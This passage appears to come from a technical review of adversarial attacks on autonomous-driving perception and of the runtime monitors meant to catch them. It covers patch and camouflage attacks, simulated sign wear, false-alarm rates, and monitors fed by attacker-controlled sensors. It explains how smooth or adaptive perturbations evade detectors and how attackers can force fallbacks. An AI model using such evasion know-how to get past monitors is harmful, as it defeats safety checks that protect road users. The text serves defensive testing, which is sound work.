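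Zhang and colleagues argue that a perturbation weak enough to escape the masking must also change each pixel only slightly, and that adversarial training handles such attacks. But they prove only the converse, that small pixel changes produce weak contrasts. The slow wave is a counterexample to the claim they need, because it produces weak contrasts while changing some pixels a lot. This gap may be hard to exploit on a small patch, which has little room for slow patterns. One of their own attacks penalised contrast at all three levels, which favours smoothness, and the defended detector still scored 88.00. Clothing that covers the whole body has more room for slow patterns, so the gap may be easier to exploit there.

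The table gives the average precision for finding people, where a higher score means a better defence. Every row includes adversarial training, and the attacks were designed with knowledge of the defence. On clean images, the detector with wavelet masking scored 96.12.

| Added defence | Flat patch | Patch on a T-shirt | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
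| None | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 | 33.43 |
| Compression that removes fine detail | 52.59 | 8.04 | 25.98 | 39.17 | 31.45 |
| NAPGuard, a trained patch finder | 82.13 | 36.84 | 27.57 | 41.31 | 46.96 |
| Wavelet masking | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 | 68.69 |

Removing fine detail made the detector slightly worse, as expected against coarse patterns. NAPGuard was the best of the earlier defences on average, but it did not help against the repeating texture, which has no separate patch to find. With two nearly invisible attacks added, wavelet masking averaged 77.11 and NAPGuard averaged 62.64.

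Both parts of the defence are necessary. Without adversarial training, wavelet masking scored only 15.86 against the repeating texture and 4.71 against the camouflage. The camouflage is limited to four muted colours to look natural, which lowers its contrast, so here the constraint helped the attacker. On another object detector, YOLOv8, wavelet masking scored 53.07 against the camouflage, while an older defence scored 60.42.

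Using several sizes of pattern also helped. With only the finest level, the score against the flat patch fell from 88.00 to 75.67. Replacing wavelets with a Fourier or cosine transform, neither of which shows where a pattern is, lowered the score to about 55, the same as with adversarial training alone.

Two other tests are less informative. The defence scored 100 on videos of people wearing real adversarial clothes, but adversarial training alone scored 99 and 100, so masking had almost no room to improve the result. The defence also scored about 90 or more against natural-looking patches, but these were ready-made, and Zhang and colleagues don't give the score without the defence.

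None of these scores measures how often a monitor would raise an alarm. If the method blurs a bold but harmless T-shirt, the detector can still find the person, so the mistake matters little. But a monitor that raised an alarm for every flagged area would raise a false alarm for each such shirt. Speed is less of a concern, because the full method took 57 milliseconds per image on a 2020 graphics card, within the 100 milliseconds available at 10 frames a second.

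### Checking whether models agree

Another approach looks for contradictions between models rather than examining the pattern. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) uses an object detector, which draws boxes, and a segmentation model, which outlines each object. A box and an outline match if they overlap enough and have the same label. Suppose the models find 10 boxes and 8 outlines, with 6 matches. Then 6/10 of the boxes and 6/8 of the outlines match, and the harmonic mean of these fractions gives a consistency score of 0.67. The system raises an alarm when the score is low.

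On 1,000 driving photographs, Chen and colleagues attacked one model at a time using PGD with a budget of 16/255. The method's AUC was above 0.85 for all 30 pairs of models and reached 0.999 for the best pair. They also report that it detected a physical patch that hid traffic signs. Even when a perturbation transferred from one model to the other, the two usually failed in different ways, such as detecting different numbers of motorcycles that weren't there. This is encouraging for detecting smooth attacks, which often transfer well, but Chen and colleagues didn't test a smooth attack, or one that pushed both models towards the same wrong answer.

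### Simulated wear on road signs

Adversarial patches look out of place, but other attacks can resemble ordinary damage. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on about 4,500 photographs of clean and damaged signs, then searched its damage settings for cracks, rust and fading that made a classifier err. Averaged over eight classifiers, the attack succeeded on 91% of images in one dataset and 93% in another. On a five-point scale, 32 people rated the results 3.66 for realism, compared with 4.17 for real signs, 2.17 for laser attacks and 1.66 for simulated shadows. The shadows rated poorly even though they imitate a natural effect.

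Irshad and colleagues also measured how the perturbations were arranged. Spatial coverage is the share of pixels that changed by more than a set amount. The last column shows the share of all changed pixels that lie in the largest connected area.

| Attack | Spectral entropy | Spatial coverage | Largest area's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beam | 4.5 | 26.6% | 0.68 |
| Shadow | 10.4 | 27.0% | 0.52 |
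| Reflected light | 14.2 | 49.3% | 0.46 |
| Wear and tear | 16.5 | 35.1% | 0.28 |

Entropy is high when a perturbation's energy is spread evenly over the spectrum. It doesn't depend on which frequencies hold the energy, so it doesn't measure smoothness. The paper describes summing the energy by direction first, but a score of 16.5 bits would need more than 90,000 bins, so the calculation probably used individual frequencies across the colour channels. If so, most of the energy can't be at low frequencies, because there are too few of them to give such a high score. Simulated wear would then be coherent and natural but not smooth, and a detector of fine detail might catch it.

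The spatial figures are easier to interpret. Wear changed less of the image than reflected light did, and its changes were more scattered. The largest connected area changed by wear covered about 10% of the image, compared with 18% for the laser and 23% for reflected light. A detector that looks for one large patch would probably do worse on wear. Irshad and colleagues present the measurements as evidence of stealth, but they didn't test a detector.

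They did test defences that try to restore the correct classification. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked signs from 4.6% to 50.7% on one dataset and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the other. Cleaning the images with a diffusion model gave 52.5% and 48.5%, but lowered accuracy on clean signs by 4 and 13 points. In the examples shown, the attack also survived simulated fog, blur and snow.

### Harmless changes that look like attacks

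Real signs also wear out, and an ordinary classifier in the same study correctly identified 90.1% of signs with real damage. Ferreira and colleagues recommend counting an alarm as justified only when the classifier errs. By that standard, a monitor that flagged every damaged sign would be wrong about nine times out of ten. Training the classifier on simulated wear raised its accuracy on real damage to 95.4%, which would make even more of those alarms unnecessary.

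Harmless changes to an image can be far larger than an attack. Suppose haze replaces 30% of the light from a scene with grey of brightness 0.8. A dark pixel at 0.2 rises to 0.38, a change of 46/255, while a typical attack changes each pixel by at most 8/255. The difference between the hazy and clear images is a faint negative of the clear one, with most of its energy at low frequencies. A detector that learned to flag strong low-frequency changes would therefore raise false alarms whenever there was mist.

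A monitor can be right to flag a foggy image. *RACF* (2026), a study of a self-driving car framework, lists fog, low light and reflective surfaces among the causes of systematic perception errors. A test should therefore label each foggy image by whether the perception model got it wrong, instead of counting all fog as harmless.

Movement can help distinguish dirt on the lens from a patch on a sign, because the dirt stays at the same pixels while the patch moves with the sign. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a detector to detect inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between successive frames. Dirt or glare on one lens could cause such inconsistencies without any attack. A printed patch appears in every camera that can see it, so the images may agree perfectly despite the attack.

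### A sound test

The tester should vary a perturbation's smoothness in steps to find out whether smoothness hides an attack from a monitor. For instance, the tester could measure smoothness by the share of the perturbation's energy that a one-pixel blur removes, and lower that share from 80% to 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The tester should measure this on the final image, since clipping and rounding can put fine detail back.

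At every step, the attack should fool the perception model on the same share of images, say 80%, much as Bonnet and colleagues held attack success fixed in their steganography experiment. Keeping that share constant may require a larger perturbation budget, and larger perturbations may be easier to detect. Testers should therefore report the perturbations' energy and the share of images on which the attack both fooled the model and escaped the monitor.

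Training and test attacks should come from different frequency bands, so that a detector can't pass just by recognising fine-grained noise. The tester could train it only on perturbations above 28 cycles per image and test it on those below, then swap the bands. All the clean images from a given drive should go into either training or testing, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.

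A test has to fix the false positive rate before comparing methods. *EvoEye* (2026), a study of driving monitors, chooses thresholds on separate validation data for target rates of 1% and 5%. The rate can still change with conditions. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), an alarm for a driving model that explains its decisions caught 78.7% of unsafe events under mild sensor noise, with false alarms on 4.1% of safe ones. Under severe noise, it caught 63.3%, and the false positive rate rose to 27.1%. That alarm compared each noisy image with its clean original, which a car on the road wouldn't have. The test should report the false positive rate separately for clear weather, fog, glare, shadows and dirt.

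Pairing each smooth attack with a harmless shadow or haze of similar energy and smoothness would also help. If the monitor flags both equally often, it is detecting smooth changes rather than attacks.

Finally, tests should include more than one kind of attacker who knows how the monitor works. Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on their defence with the flat patch. Limiting the patch's contrast was the most damaging of the three against masking alone, lowering the score to 58.78, but the least damaging against masking with adversarial training, where the score was 92.71. They reported the worst result in each case, which is the right figure for a security claim.

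### How many alarms would be real

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a false positive rate of 5% means 1,800 false alarms an hour. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is attacked and the monitor catches 95% of those. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.00001\times 0.95}{0.00001\times 0.95+0.99999\times 0.05}\approx\frac{1}{5{,}264}$$

So only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. Lower false positive rates help, if the monitor can still catch 95% of attacks.

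| False positive rate | False alarms per hour | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 1 in 5,264 |
| 1% | 360 | 1 in 1,054 |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | about 1 in 2 |

Confirming the lowest rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent clean frames with no false alarms. That is over 8 hours of video even if every frame were independent, and much more in practice.

A monitor can also wait for several alarms in a row. This filters out fewer false alarms when they come from coherent changes, because a shadow that triggers the alarm in one frame will probably trigger it in the next ten. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur with probability $0.05^3$, or about 4.5 times an hour. Waiting for three would add only 0.2 seconds' delay, and the monitor would still catch about 86% of attacks that lasted three frames.

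### Safety gained and availability lost

Even a correct alarm is useful only if it prevents harm. Salvi and colleagues account for this with three measures. In their version, the safety gain is the share of frames in which the model makes an error and the monitor catches it. The residual hazard is the share in which the monitor misses an error. The availability cost is the share in which the monitor intervenes when there is no error.

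Several monitors were tested on driving photographs. They used weather, scene, time of day and image quality to predict when an object detector would miss a car. The table covers only hazardous misses, where the missed car was in the vehicle's path.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
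| Readable "fuzzy" rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses, but it also intervened unnecessarily in 77% of all frames. Intervening at random that often would catch about 77% of the misses. The test had only about a dozen hazardous frames, so the difference is roughly one frame. Salvi and colleagues favour the rule-based monitor because, they say, it protects the system without reducing availability much. Their figures support the claim about availability but not the one about protection, since the monitor caught none of the hazardous misses. The researchers attribute this to having already restricted the system to conditions where it works well, which left little for the monitor to improve.

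The first two columns should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but they don't, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

Measuring what happens to the vehicle is more convincing. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) ran 54 simulated driving scenarios. All ended safely when the controller received perfect information, but only 9 did when it relied on the learned perception model. A module that corrected the model's output during the drive made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe and kept the other 9 safe. In the 12 runs that stayed unsafe, the perception errors fell outside the range that the module had learned from data. An attacker would look for such errors, though these runs didn't include an attacker.

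### When the attacker can reach the monitor's inputs

Engineers can often accept an imperfect monitor if they know how often it fails. If the monitor misses 5% of hazards at random, they can calculate the remaining risk and add a second safeguard. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows that this reasoning fails when an attacker controls some of the monitor's inputs, because the errors then have no rate. The setting is a mobile phone network, where a monitor switches from a learned controller to a simpler, verified one when cells approach overload.

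The same basic argument applies to a car with two distance sensors, one of which an attacker controls. If one sensor reads 10 metres and the other reads 50, either the vehicle ahead is close and the second reading is false, or it is far away and the first is false. Both explanations fit the readings, so averaging them or doing any other computation on them can't show which is true. A third sensor outside the attacker's control would settle it.

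In general, if an attacker controls $q$ channels, the monitor must still be able to tell whether the system is safe when any $2q$ channels are removed. Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary for a monitor that guarantees safety without interrupting a system well inside its limits. It is also sufficient if the measurements have no random noise. The guarantee holds up to a certain number of attacked channels and then fails, rather than weakening gradually.

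Below that condition, a monitor can still keep the system safe by acting on the worst explanation that fits the data. In a simulation with a safe limit of 1, the overload reached 52.9 when the monitor accepted the attacker's preferred explanation, but only 0.58 when it assumed the worst and switched to the fallback. Channels the attacker couldn't influence helped most. With three of them, the simulated network could tolerate six corrupted channels instead of two.

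These numbers come from a linear model of a phone network and don't carry over to cameras. But a monitor that receives only the same camera image as the perception model has no independent information to check the model against. Laser ranging can confirm that something solid is ahead, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that simple sensor signals can't check a purely semantic judgement, such as what a sign means. A stored map of speed limits might be able to check the reading of a speed limit sign.

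Al-Eryani finds that when a system assumes the worst, an attacker who can push it close to its limit can force the fallback at will. In a phone network, this means worse service, but in a car whose fallback is to brake hard, it could mean an emergency stop on a highway.
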